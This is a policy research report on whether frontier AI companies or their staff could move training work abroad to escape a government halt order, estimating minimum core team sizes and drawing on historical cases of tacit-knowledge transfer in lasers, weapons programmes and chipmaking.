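# Moving frontier AI research staff abroad: visas, willingness and tacit knowledge

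## What does moving an AI project's staff abroad involve?

A company builds a large AI model in a training run, in which thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's numerical settings, called weights, until it does well on the data. Most runs are small and of little interest to governments. A frontier run aims to produce a model at least as capable as the best existing ones. The model first goes through pretraining, the large-scale stage, in which it learns from an enormous body of text, code and other material, mostly by predicting what comes next. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's skills and behaviour, for instance by training it on worked examples and rewarding it for solving set tasks. Only a few companies carry out frontier runs, and nearly all of them are American or Chinese.

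A developer that wants to continue this work in another country needs chips, employees, money and intellectual property there, according to Anders Woodruff's essay *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. The chips have to sit in data centres with enough electricity, and the money has to pass through banks. The intellectual property is mainly the weights of existing models and the code for training new ones, without which the developer would have to start again from whatever is public. In this report, the home state is the country the project leaves, and the host state is the country it moves to.

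People differ from the other three items because they can leave with part of the project in their heads. How much they can then do elsewhere depends on the size of the core team, the smallest group that can fill every role needed to complete a frontier run from start to finish. It also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down.

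### Why the question arises

Interest in relocation comes largely from the idea of a halt order, a binding government order to stop training or developing frontier models. Such orders are hypothetical so far. An order binds only developers in the state that issues it, so if the same people can resume the work under another government, the order only delays the work and may push it towards weaker oversight. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, writes that states competing over AI rules must trade off regulatory arbitrage (firms shifting activity to the more lenient jurisdiction) against a patchwork of conflicting regimes. He expects clubs of like-minded countries to try to harmonise their rules, and expects their differing interests to get in the way. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued that one laboratory voluntarily pausing alone would only change who leads,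 and that a credible slowdown needs well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together and verify one another (Quartz, 2026).

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for the government to have legal authority to block or deter dangerous AI deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), dated 30 November, goes further. It outlines legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded outside evaluators, speed limits on AI systems improving their own successors, and pacing the frontier. The proposal includes "blocking the training or deployment" of models that pass certain capability thresholds when safety and security have not kept up, as quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety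 concerns*.

A government that controls only public releases leaves a developer free to train a model and use it internally. Once the government can block training, a developer that disagrees has a reason to consider moving abroad.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that progress past successive capability thresholds should depend on proof of sufficient safeguards (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*). A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders comes closer to ordering a halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on "superintelligent" AI.

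### Three kinds of move

How hard it is to move staff depends a good deal on what the home state thinks of the move. Three situations are easy to run together:

- Permitted growth. A developer opens or enlarges offices abroad over several years, and the home state does not object.
- Open departure. A developer that may still lawfully train at home decides to leave, against the government's wishes, because it dislikes the regulation or the politics.
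- Resumption after a halt. The home state has ordered training to stop, and the developer, or some of its former staff, try to start again elsewhere.

Some permitted expansion abroad is already under way. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would triple its workforce outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to triple international headcount, add offices following latest funding round* (2025) put more than 100 of the new hires in Dublin, London and Zurich, with Zurich reportedly focused on research. National Technology News' *Anthropic plans global hiring surge as Claude usage accelerates outside the US* (2025) put the hundred in Dublin and London alone, and said separately that the company would expand its research operation in Zurich and open its first Asian office in Tokyo. Neither report gives a number of researchers. Anthropic also planned to grow its applied AI team fivefold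 to meet demand from foreign customers, so many of these jobs probably have little to do with training models.

By October 2026, Anthropic's share prospectus listed subsidiaries and operations in the UK, the EU, Canada and the Asia-Pacific region, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). The company also warned investors in the prospectus that future US export controls on advanced chips could constrain its expansion abroad.

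Other developers also have research staff overseas. OpenAI has offices in London and Zurich. Google DeepMind, which trains Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London, so Google has had frontier researchers working outside the United States for years. But these researchers rely on their American parent companies for money and chips, and it is unclear whether they could continue their work abroad if the parent company or the US government cut them off.

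### Could a US developer leave?

In a Redwood Research essay, Woodruff argues that an AI company trying to leave openly and escape US leverage altogether probably could not, because the executive branch would stop it. The company could not just register in Europe and keep renting American data centres, since Washington could still put pressure on it through them. It would have to move its assets out, and Woodruff thinks the president could already block that without a new vote in Congress. Export rules cover the chips, and emergency-powers law allows the government to freeze funds and block transactions.

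Secrecy would not help. Smugglers often move chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would need to move millions, and the banks, shippers and cloud providers that helped it would face penalties of their own. Woodruff also thinks the government would probably have the political will to block a move, since officials would see a leading AI company's departure as they would a defence contractor moving abroad, and blocking it would probably be popular in both parties.

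That leaves what Woodruff calls a "cut losses and escape" strategy, in which people leave without the assets. Woodruff concedes that the measures described in the essay probably would not stop individuals from leaving with their private money, but expects them to fail anyway. They would need a new chip supply that US pressure on manufacturers could not cut off, and they would lose American investors and every international bank that wants to do business in the United States. They would also have to rebuild the weights and code they left behind, or take them illegally and risk detection when a highly capable model appeared without a long training run to account for it. Woodruff judges the knowledge in their heads "probably insufficient to compete" with companies that stayed, but gives this point only one sentence and no evidence.

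*Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, by Anton Leicht, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Leicht was writing a week after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, when some Europeans and Canadians were talking about bringing the company over. He argues that frontier developers are "fairly thin wrappers around available compute", and that these people had mistaken Anthropic for a software company, which could move if its engineers were persuaded to. Anthropic had around a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips coming online at one project alone, while the EU's entire public AI computing capacity was roughly 57,000 accelerators, or about one for every seventeen of those chips, ignoring differences between them. The most ambitious European plans were years behind the American construction schedule.

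Leicht also argues that a move abroad would have made it harder for Anthropic to raise capital. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time and wanted to do so before OpenAI. Moving would have meant starting again with investors and listing on a smaller exchange.

Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in New York on 19 November 2026, the largest initial public offering on record, according to WPXI. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus disclosed $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) adds that many of its agreements with computing partners are non-cancelable or require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, and that Amazon and Google are both suppliers and among its largest shareholders.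 A company with such commitments could not follow its engineers abroad without defaulting on its main suppliers or renegotiating with them.

Leicht and Woodruff disagree about expansion abroad that Washington permits. Leicht wants allied democracies to gradually attract a sizeable minority of American developers' computing and business through government contracts, lighter copyright rules for training, and investment from pension and sovereign wealth funds. He insists that they do this in close contact with Washington, which would keep some say over technology transfer. He also asks enthusiasts to avoid public offers, because Anthropic would have to reject them loudly to avoid further retaliation. Woodruff, of Redwood Research, is more pessimistic and expects even a gradual shift of employees and data centres to bring substantial backlash. Anthropic's foreign expansion went ahead in public,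 which so far supports Leicht's view on offices but is much weaker evidence about moving frontier runs. The Biden administration required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, a rule since rescinded.

### Objections and replies

One reader of Woodruff's essay asked how its argument fit with a president who was going out of his way to allow chip sales to China. Woodruff took this as weak evidence that the administration might be more permissive than he had assumed, but thought the cases differed. Chip sales bring profits to American firms and can be presented as a way of spreading American technology. A government can also tighten them later, whereas a company that has left is hard to bring back.

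Another reader doubted that current export rules cover model weights. If that is right, the claim that taking the weights abroad "would be illegal" holds only if the government acts in time, through emergency powers or a new rule. A third reader pointed out that over two years or more, where today's chips are matters less than where manufacturers install the next generation. This weakens any argument based on existing data centres, but it barely weakens Woodruff's point about supply, because the United States can also put pressure on the manufacturers.

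Some readers thought the essay was too gentle. One argued that there may be nowhere to go, because any country rich enough to host a frontier developer is already in the sphere of influence of the United States, China or the EU. Others suggested Canada or Saudi Arabia as destinations. Another reader would have based the whole case on investors, citing $340 billion of venture investment in the US in 2025 against $58 billion in Europe.

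The most important objection about staff was the example of Mistral, a French developer founded and largely staffed by people who had worked at Meta and Google DeepMind. Companies like it hire from American laboratories and buy American chips, and the US government either does not object or approves. Woodruff agreed that US staff can probably move abroad, including to join foreign companies, but defended the narrower claim that intellectual property, money and enough chips could not go with them. He added that mass departures would provoke a political response that the small number of people leaving for Mistral does not.

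In May 2023 Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the draft AI Act, but within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. Withdrawing its service from the EU would have cost OpenAI revenue but moved no researchers or chips, so the threat is poor evidence about relocation in the sense used here. Woodruff thinks US developers can no longer use the threat of relocation as leverage, since the government knows it can block the move.

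Woodruff and Leicht both ask whether a developer could leave and stay competitive with American rivals that keep training, and neither is mainly concerned with a halt order. Staying competitive is a demanding standard. WPXI reports that Amodei calls even a six-week delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a halt order stopped every American developer, a team that resumed abroad would no longer have to keep pace with them, and a slow, expensive restart might still be worth attempting. This would weaken the commercial part of Woodruff's case, but the political part would get stronger, because a government that issued such an order would presumably be much more determined to stop people leaving.

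### What the dispute leaves open about people

Both sides discuss chips and money at length but say little about staff. The Redwood Research essay mentions moving "hundreds if not thousands" of employees, which may be a fair guess for a whole company, but a core team could be far smaller. Neither side estimates how small, or how much of the team's knowledge is in documents that a new group could work from. The core team shrinks further if research agents, AI systems that carry out research or engineering tasks over many steps with limited supervision, can fill in for colleagues who stay behind, provided the agents are available in the host state. Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Mint.

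Woodruff concedes that staff can probably move, but several things could prevent it. They would need visas and work permits from the host state, perhaps quickly and perhaps for a hundred people at once. They would also have to want to go, and one reader suspected that the debate underrates how American the people running these companies feel. A government can act against individuals as well as companies. Anthropic's prospectus lists "targeted immigration or visa actions affecting our personnel" among its risks, IANS reported, and some states, including China, can impose exit bans, which prevent a person from leaving the country. Even after staff leave, American law might still apply to what they do abroad, which is known as extraterritorial reach, so an American engineer in Zurich or Toronto might be breaking the law by going back to work.

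## How few people can train a frontier model?

Published figures for the size of an AI training team run from about five people to several hundred, largely because they count different things. The biggest numbers come from author lists, in which developers credit everyone who contributed to a model. Far fewer people run the training job, watching it around the clock and repairing it when something breaks. The size of the core team is probably between these two numbers. Developers do not publish it, so outsiders have to infer it.

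Staffing figures for Google's models vary widely. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026) credits 88 people in just the part of its list from Aagnes to Hauth, for a model that anyone can download. Sebastian Borgeaud, pretraining lead for Google's flagship Gemini 3, said "maybe 150-200 people" worked on pretraining from day to day, according to TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*. Vlad Feinberg, who leads an area of pretraining at Google DeepMind, recalls in The Peterman Post's *Google DeepMind Pre-Training Lead* that about five people kept the 40-day run going for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a smaller and faster model.

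### The roles a run needs

To complete a frontier run, a developer has to cover six kinds of work:

- Data. People collect, filter and mix the text and code that the model learns from, and increasingly use other models to write more of it.
- Architecture and scaling experiments. Researchers choose the network's design and training settings by testing them in small runs, and predict from those how a much larger run will turn out.
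- Distributed-training systems. Engineers write the software that spreads one model over thousands of chips. They also write kernels, the low-level programs that do the basic calculations on each chip, a skill for which Feinberg sees "voracious demand" across frontier laboratories.
- Cluster operations. Somebody has to keep the chips, network and storage working and replace whatever fails.
- Reinforcement learning. In this part of post-training, staff build tasks with automatic checks and reward the model for solving them.
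- Evaluation. Testers measure whether a change helped and whether the finished model is any good.

One person can cover more than one of these. Feinberg's researchers both design a model's recipe and operate the training run, and he thinks nobody can separate the two jobs. During the Flash run, they took daily turns monitoring it, kept the training stable, and rushed out fixes when a gap in the data or a slow data feed left expensive chips idle. Architecture also overlaps with systems work, because his team chooses the network's shapes to suit the chips' memory and communication speed.

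Round-the-clock monitoring sets a minimum team size. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty takes just over four people working 40-hour weeks. Feinberg's crew managed with five by splitting shifts between Paris and Mountain View, and he says they did not sleep much. A team that had moved to a single city would have to work night shifts.

Evaluation looks harder to combine with other jobs than it sounds. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) credits 25 people for research and data, 19 for evaluation and 17 for infrastructure on a web-research agent from the Chinese developer StepFun. Nearly a third of the staff worked on evaluation, on a project narrower than a frontier run. A very small team could plausibly have the same people handle architecture, systems and monitoring of the training run, but it would probably still want one or two full-time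 people each for data, reinforcement learning and evaluation.

### OpenAI's estimate for GPT-4

In an OpenAI podcast released in April 2025, Sam Altman talked to three of the people behind GPT-4.5, a very large model launched that February. He recalled that the work had taken hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort. Press coverage took this to be about GPT-4, while Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the recording, applies it to GPT-4.5. Altman then asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI now knew. Alex Paino, who had worked on pretraining GPT-4.5, estimated 5 to 10 people. Whichever model Altman meant, that is at least a twentyfold reduction.

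The notes describe some of the work these hundreds of people did. The project began about two years before the launch, when OpenAI knew that a big new cluster of chips was coming. Staff spent roughly a year preparing for the run, including doing large trial runs to find problems early. Machine-learning and systems specialists worked out the model's design together over six to nine months. OpenAI also had to rebuild its software so that the run could span several clusters, because one could no longer supply enough computing power.

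Much of that work stays useful afterwards. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says the resulting system could retrain GPT-4 with far fewer people and fewer breakdowns. Paino's estimate therefore applies to people who could draw on two further years of OpenAI's tools, data and experience. Paino also gave it in conversation, about a model that was already two years old.

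### Why rebuilding takes fewer people

Feinberg describes a software project as a chain of milestones that engineers can mostly plan in advance. In research, any milestone may turn out to be unreachable, and whether the team reaches it affects which ones are worth trying next. Good researchers estimate an idea's chance of success before spending months on it, but they still have to test several for each one that succeeds. A team rebuilding an existing model knows which ideas succeeded, so most of what was research becomes engineering.

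Most of the spending goes on failed ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. OpenAI spends about ten times as much on computing as the other two, which Epoch attributes to a frontier company having to pay for experiments to choose among many plausible directions. Nobody has published the same split for staff, but people have to design each experiment and interpret the results, so staff time is probably divided similarly.

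A developer's next pretraining run usually uses more computing than any it has done before, so the developer cannot rehearse it at full scale. Feinberg's researchers write a recipe for training at any given size and a rule for predicting the model's final error, and they test both on smaller runs. If the prediction is wrong at full size, they find out only by doing the full run. A team repeating last year's run knows roughly what error to expect at each stage, so it can tell a harmless fluctuation from a real fault. OpenAI's staff had no such guide for GPT-4.5 and compared reading its noisy signals to reading tea leaves, according to Deciphr AI's notes. They also had to deal with new hardware, which fails far more often in its first months than later on.

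Developers behind the frontier benefit even from work they never saw. Epoch AI says advances spread when researchers gossip or change employers, and when laboratories reconstruct them from public information. It also points to "four minute mile" effects, where other developers put more effort into an approach once someone has shown that it works. A relocated team has this advantage when reproducing models already on the market, but not when trying to build something better.

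However, some of what lets so few people rebuild a model would be hard to take abroad. Paino's 5 to 10 people would have OpenAI's code, its prepared data and a working cluster. Staff who left without the company's property, as Woodruff imagines in the Redwood Research essay, would start from their memories and public software.

### What a small company managed

Arcee AI, a San Francisco start-up, is a better guide to that situation. According to VentureBeat, it had 30 employees and just under $50 million in total capital when it spent about $20 million on a single 33-day training run. The result was Trinity Large, which Arcee pretrained on 17 trillion tokens (fragments of text). The model has 400 billion parameters, or weights, and uses about 13 billion of them for each token.

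Arcee hired outside specialists for two of the six roles, data and cluster operations. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 named authors, 16 from Arcee and 7 from Prime Intellect, which managed the cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. DatologyAI, which appears in the author line as a team, curated all of the pretraining data and also used its own software to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code.

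The team also borrowed heavily from published work. It adapted an open-source training framework and an open-source version of Muon, a method for updating the weights, and took parts of its design from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It practiced on two smaller models, Nano and Mini, before training the large one. If no training step finished within three minutes, an automated system sent an alert, so nobody had to watch the run all night. The staff still had many problems to solve themselves. For example, the first runs of the large model were unstable, which led them to invent a new way of balancing work among the parts of the network.

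At first, this did not bring Arcee very close to the frontier. Its model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, reports that neither the preview version nor the model Arcee compared it with scored above 24% on AIME 2025, a set of contest mathematics problems. The best reasoning models of the time solved nearly all of them. The comparison is a little unfair, since Arcee had given the preview only light post-training, on 20 billion tokens. In April 2026 it released a reasoning version, which The Decoder describes as built to compete with Anthropic's Claude Opus on agent tasks, though that was a goal and not a measured result.

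Trinity is good evidence that a few dozen people, working with vendors, can pretrain a large model on a couple of thousand chips. It is weak evidence about how many people a frontier run needs, because frontier runs use many more chips and depend much more on reinforcement learning.

### Team sizes on record

The table lists these figures alongside others from technical reports. No single test covers all the models, so the estimates of how far each is from the frontier are rough. The estimates for the Chinese models rely on Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead.

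| Model, developer and year | People | What the figure counts | Distance from the frontier at release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3, Google, 2025 | 150–200 | Staff working daily on pretraining | At the frontier | TeamDay |
| o1, OpenAI, 2024 | About 260 | Authors, executives included | At the frontier | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot AI, 2025 | More than 100 | Authors | Up to about a year | *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* |
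| MiMo-V2-Flash, Xiaomi, 2026 | 125 | Authors | Up to about a year | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| MiniMax-01, MiniMax, 2025 | 89 | Authors | Up to about a year | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Olmo 3, Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 67 | Authors | Well behind | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| A.X K1, SK Telecom, 2026 | 25 core, 35 others | Contributors | Well behind | Cheon and colleagues |
| Solar Open 2, Upstage, 2026 | 39 core, 13 others | Contributors | Well behind | Park and colleagues |
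| Trinity Large, Arcee, 2026 | 23, plus the DatologyAI team | Authors from two companies and a vendor | Well behind | Sirovatka and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google, 2024 | About 5 | Rotation that kept the run going | A smaller model from a frontier developer | The Peterman Post |

Several of these counts come from the bibliographies of other reports, which print the full author lists. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, lists the Kimi K2 names. The two South Korean reports, *A.X K1 Technical Report* (Cheon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026), are more helpful than most because they separate core contributors from the rest.

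Olmo 3 is fully open, meaning the Allen Institute for AI publishes its data and code as well as its weights. The alphabetical order of its author list restarts after the first 30 names, which suggests a core group of about 30, followed by 31 further contributors and a handful of senior researchers. The institute's previous model, Olmo 2, had 42 authors, so the list grew by more than half in about a year, even though the team was not racing the largest companies.

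### What author lists get wrong

Author lists overstate the size of the core team. Some names belong to executives, such as Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and is on the Gemma 4 list, and Altman, who is on OpenAI's list for o1. Others belong to occasional advisers. Of the 13 non-core contributors to Solar Open 2, 11 work at universities. Large companies also credit the same people on several models. Borgeaud and Feinberg, who have both had leading jobs on Gemini, are also on the Gemma 4 list. Finally, some people have changed affiliation since they did the work, including 10 of the 60 people listed by Cheon and colleagues.

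Author lists also leave out people whose absence a team would notice if it moved abroad, such as chip makers' engineers. Arcee's new Nvidia chips had recurring faults until updated firmware, presumably written by Nvidia's staff, gradually reduced them. The lists seldom include the contractors who write and grade training examples or the people who run the data centre. They also don't credit the volunteers and employees of other companies who maintain the open-source software.

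Few of these uncredited workers would need to emigrate. The host state's data centres have their own technicians, and contractors can often work from anywhere. Vendors such as Nvidia and Prime Intellect are less dependable, because they are American and the US government could put pressure on them. If a vendor withdrew, the relocated team would have to do the work itself and would need more core staff.

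### How large the core team has to be

The number depends on what the team is trying to do. Suppose it only wants to finish a run already under way. The five people on the Flash rotation could keep a run of modest size going, but they had Google's infrastructure behind them. A relocated team would have to restart the run from its saved state on different chips, so it would need more systems and operations staff. The Trinity report lists seven people from Prime Intellect, which is a rough guide to how many more. Adding a few people for post-training and evaluation brings the total to 15 to 20, or perhaps 10 if the host's data-centre operator looks after the hardware. A run as ambitious as GPT-4.5 would take more people, since OpenAI launched it with problems still unsolved and kept improving it as it ran.

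Reproducing last year's frontier model is a larger job. For a team with the original code, data and a comparable cluster, OpenAI's estimate of 5 to 10 people is a reasonable minimum. But that estimate was for a 2023 model, and developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, so 10 to 20 seems safer for a model only a year old.

For a team without the code and data, the best comparison is with the Chinese developers that run up to a year behind the frontier. Their contributor lists have about 89 to 125 names. Core contributors make up about 42% of the A.X K1 list, 75% of the Solar Open 2 list, and 45% of the Olmo 3 list if the names after its alphabetical order restarts are the non-core contributors, as they seem to be. Applying those shares to 89 and 125 names gives a core team of roughly 40 to 90. This crude estimate assumes that Moonshot, Xiaomi and MiniMax credit people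 much as the other developers do. It is consistent with the smaller core groups in the table, of 25 to 40 people, which built models well short of last year's frontier.

Staying at the frontier takes the most people. Between 150 and 200 people worked on Gemini 3's pretraining, not counting the staff for reinforcement learning and the rest of post-training. StepFun credited 61 people on a single agent, and adding at least that many brings the total to between 200 and 300. OpenAI's list for o1 has about 260 people, although it includes executives and others outside the technical work. Leading developers could need fewer people than they use, but nobody seems to have tried to keep up with far fewer.

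Companies' total headcounts are a poor guide to any of these figures. VentureBeat compares Arcee's 30 people with the thousands of engineers at OpenAI and Google, but most of those engineers do not work on training the next model. Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, by Nathan Lambert, an author of Olmo 3, draws partly on private conversations with laboratory leaders. Lambert finds that the core modelling teams in the most effective organisations stay small as the company grows, and he advises them to work in one room where they can. A team split between two countries would lose the advantage of sharing a room, even if it faced no legal difficulty.

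A team that took the weights of a recent model with it could delay some of its hiring. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training and more reinforcement learning. A relocated group with good weights might therefore do without most of a pretraining staff for a year or more, but not indefinitely. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI had trouble with pretraining and has now fixed it, so even a company with hundreds of researchers can struggle with this part of the work.

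If a halt order also stopped its American rivals, a group of 40 to 90 people could explore new ideas more slowly than a full laboratory without falling behind them, but Chinese developers would continue their work. AI research agents might let any of these groups manage with fewer people.

The low estimates assume that the team includes every specialist it needs. In a group of 15, a role could go unfilled if one specialist in reinforcement learning or cluster operations declined to move. To have a backup for each role, a project would need to recruit perhaps twice the minimum. Even then, the core team for finishing a run, or for rebuilding last year's model with the original code, would number in the tens.

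## Was written knowledge enough to move other technologies?

The estimates of core team size assume that people and documents can partly substitute for each other. Sociologists and historians have studied how far this was true of lasers, weapons and other technologies. Groups with only the documents usually struggled at first, and several took longer than the people they were copying, but many of the well-funded ones eventually succeeded.

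### What people know but cannot write down

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who emigrated to Britain and turned to philosophy. Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts from the observation that we know things we cannot tell. He could ride a bicycle, for example, but could not say how he kept his balance. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Polanyi also had a political purpose. He opposed state planning of science, and argued that a state could never possess knowledge so personal to the scientists who had it.

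People now use the term for at least three different things:

- Unrecorded knowledge is what somebody could write down but nobody has. The people who have it may be busy or secretive, or may not realise that it matters.
- Distributed knowledge is spread across a team. Each member knows a part of the work and knows whom to ask about the rest, so the group can do something that no single member could fully describe.
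- Practised skill comes only from doing the work and getting it wrong, as with Polanyi's bicycle.

An engineer who moves abroad can write down unrecorded knowledge after arriving, given time and a reason to remember it. Knowledge spread across a group survives only if enough of its members move together. Skill gained through practice moves with the person who has it, but a newcomer may need years to learn it, even with that person nearby.

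The British sociologist Harry Collins did much of the early research on tacit knowledge. According to a review by Taber (2013), his later work holds that a good deal of this knowledge belongs to a whole society, beyond any one team, and that individuals draw on it by living there. On this view, a small group that emigrates leaves behind a community of people who do similar work.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

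In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins began visiting British laboratories to learn how they were copying it. He found seven by asking people at each one which others they knew of, and a questionnaire sent to every physics department in the country turned up no more. He interviewed members of all seven and, later, of the five North American laboratories that had helped pass on the technique.

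Collins (1974) reports in *The TEA Set* that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Four of the twelve main transfers of know-how he traced involved people moving for a longer period, for instance on a fellowship or student placement. He also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser.

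The papers left out some knowledge that its owners did not know they had. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes, and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins thought the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

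Competition also limited what scientists shared. They would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing else. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to prove that you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it.

Collins admitted that he had chosen a case that suited his argument. The field was new, so physicists had not picked up its skills during their training, and much of the knowledge was visible in the apparatus. His later paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), describes a much longer delay. Russian scientists had measured how little energy a vibrating sapphire loses, and Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat the measurement. Collins attributed at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

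### Weapons programmes with documents and no designers

A study by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, reprinted in MacKenzie (1996), *Knowing Machines*, looks at nuclear weapons, which are a harder test because governments wanted them badly and spent heavily on them. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories about unclassified aspects of how designers work, and compared the answers with histories of national programmes.

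By the 1980s American nuclear weapon designers had some of the world's fastest computers and simulation programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs were approximations and that knowing when to trust them took judgement. A new designer with a good physics background needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty in the mid-1970s. Another had tried to put what he knew into a classified textbook and given up. Senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production, so no individual's judgement was final.

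The histories are more useful for the question of relocation, because they include programmes that began with very different mixtures of papers and people.

| Programme | What it had from an earlier programme | Start | First successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing to copy | 1942 | 1945 |
| Soviet Union | A detailed description from a spy | 1945 | 1949 |
| United Kingdom | More than twenty people who had worked at the American laboratory | 1947 | 1952 |
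| France | People who had worked on materials but not on design | 1955 | 1960 |
| China | General training from Soviet experts, and some papers they left behind | About 1955 | 1964 |

The Soviet Union tried to copy the American atomic bomb from documents alone and took slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Officials questioned why the programme's scientific leader needed as many as 70 people, but he turned out to need many times that number.

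The British programme is closer to the case of AI researchers leaving a company without its property. Its scientists had to leave their written records in the United States, so they compiled a working manual from memory. They could list the parts and explain the principle, but their knowledge of how to make things was patchy, and none of them had worked on every part of the original project. They also had to repeat experiments whose results they had left behind. Planners in 1944 had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 staff, covering reactors as well as weapons. By early 1952 the programme employed more than 5,000 people, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon.

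The Americans had similar trouble inside their own country. In 1952 they opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, built around a group of about forty people. Its staff could read everything the first laboratory, Los Alamos, had written, but relations between the two were poor. Livermore's first two tests failed, though partly because it had deliberately tried something new.

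These durations are rough evidence about tacit knowledge, because the programmes also had to produce scarce materials, which took much of the time and most of the money, and British weapons scientists had to compete with other departments for skilled staff. The interviewed designers also had a motive to stress judgement, since it was an argument against a proposed test ban that threatened their work. MacKenzie and Spinardi answer that laboratory staff who supported the ban did not deny the role of judgement.

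*Barriers to bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons. In past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, even with the right information and expertise, results depended on how managers organised the work and on the social setting. The same obstacles appeared in South Africa's programme and in that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese terrorist group. Secret programmes had an extra handicap, because secrecy restricts how knowledge spreads among the people doing the work.

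Her later book, *Barriers to Bioweapons* (Ouagrham-Gormley, 2015), draws on archives and interviews with former American and Soviet scientists. It concludes that bioweapons programmes rarely achieved what their sponsors expected, however much they invested. Living organisms behave unpredictably, so bioweapons are probably an extreme case, and a programme can fail for many reasons besides poor teamwork. According to George Mason University (2024), she has since argued that new tools, including AI, do not remove the obstacle, because using them takes expertise of its own.

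### Chip engineers who took their know-how with them

Liang Mong-song, a senior research manager at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung, which then brought out a new generation of chips slightly ahead of TSMC. In late 2017 he became joint chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which was then struggling with 28-nanometre chips (a smaller number means a newer generation). SMIC started selling 14-nanometre chips at the end of 2019, about four years after TSMC reached a comparable stage. Its first 7-nanometre chips appeared in 2021, about three years after TSMC's.

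In a resignation letter that leaked in December 2020, though he stayed in the job, Liang wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had taken SMIC from 28 to 7 nanometres in about three years, which he said usually takes a decade or more. Former colleagues from Taiwan had joined him, but there seems to be no reliable public count of them, and most of the 2,000 must have been SMIC's own people. Liang had an obvious interest in making the achievement sound large. Even so, SMIC had already been working for years with foreign equipment and thousands of staff, and it moved much faster after he arrived. A few experienced people can apparently make a big difference to an organisation that already has most of what it needs.

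Without such an organisation, they may achieve very little. In August 2020 Nikkei Asia reported that two new Chinese chipmakers, HSMC in Wuhan and QXIC in Jinan, had together hired more than 100 TSMC veterans. HSMC ran out of money and dismissed its staff in 2021, before manufacturing chips commercially.

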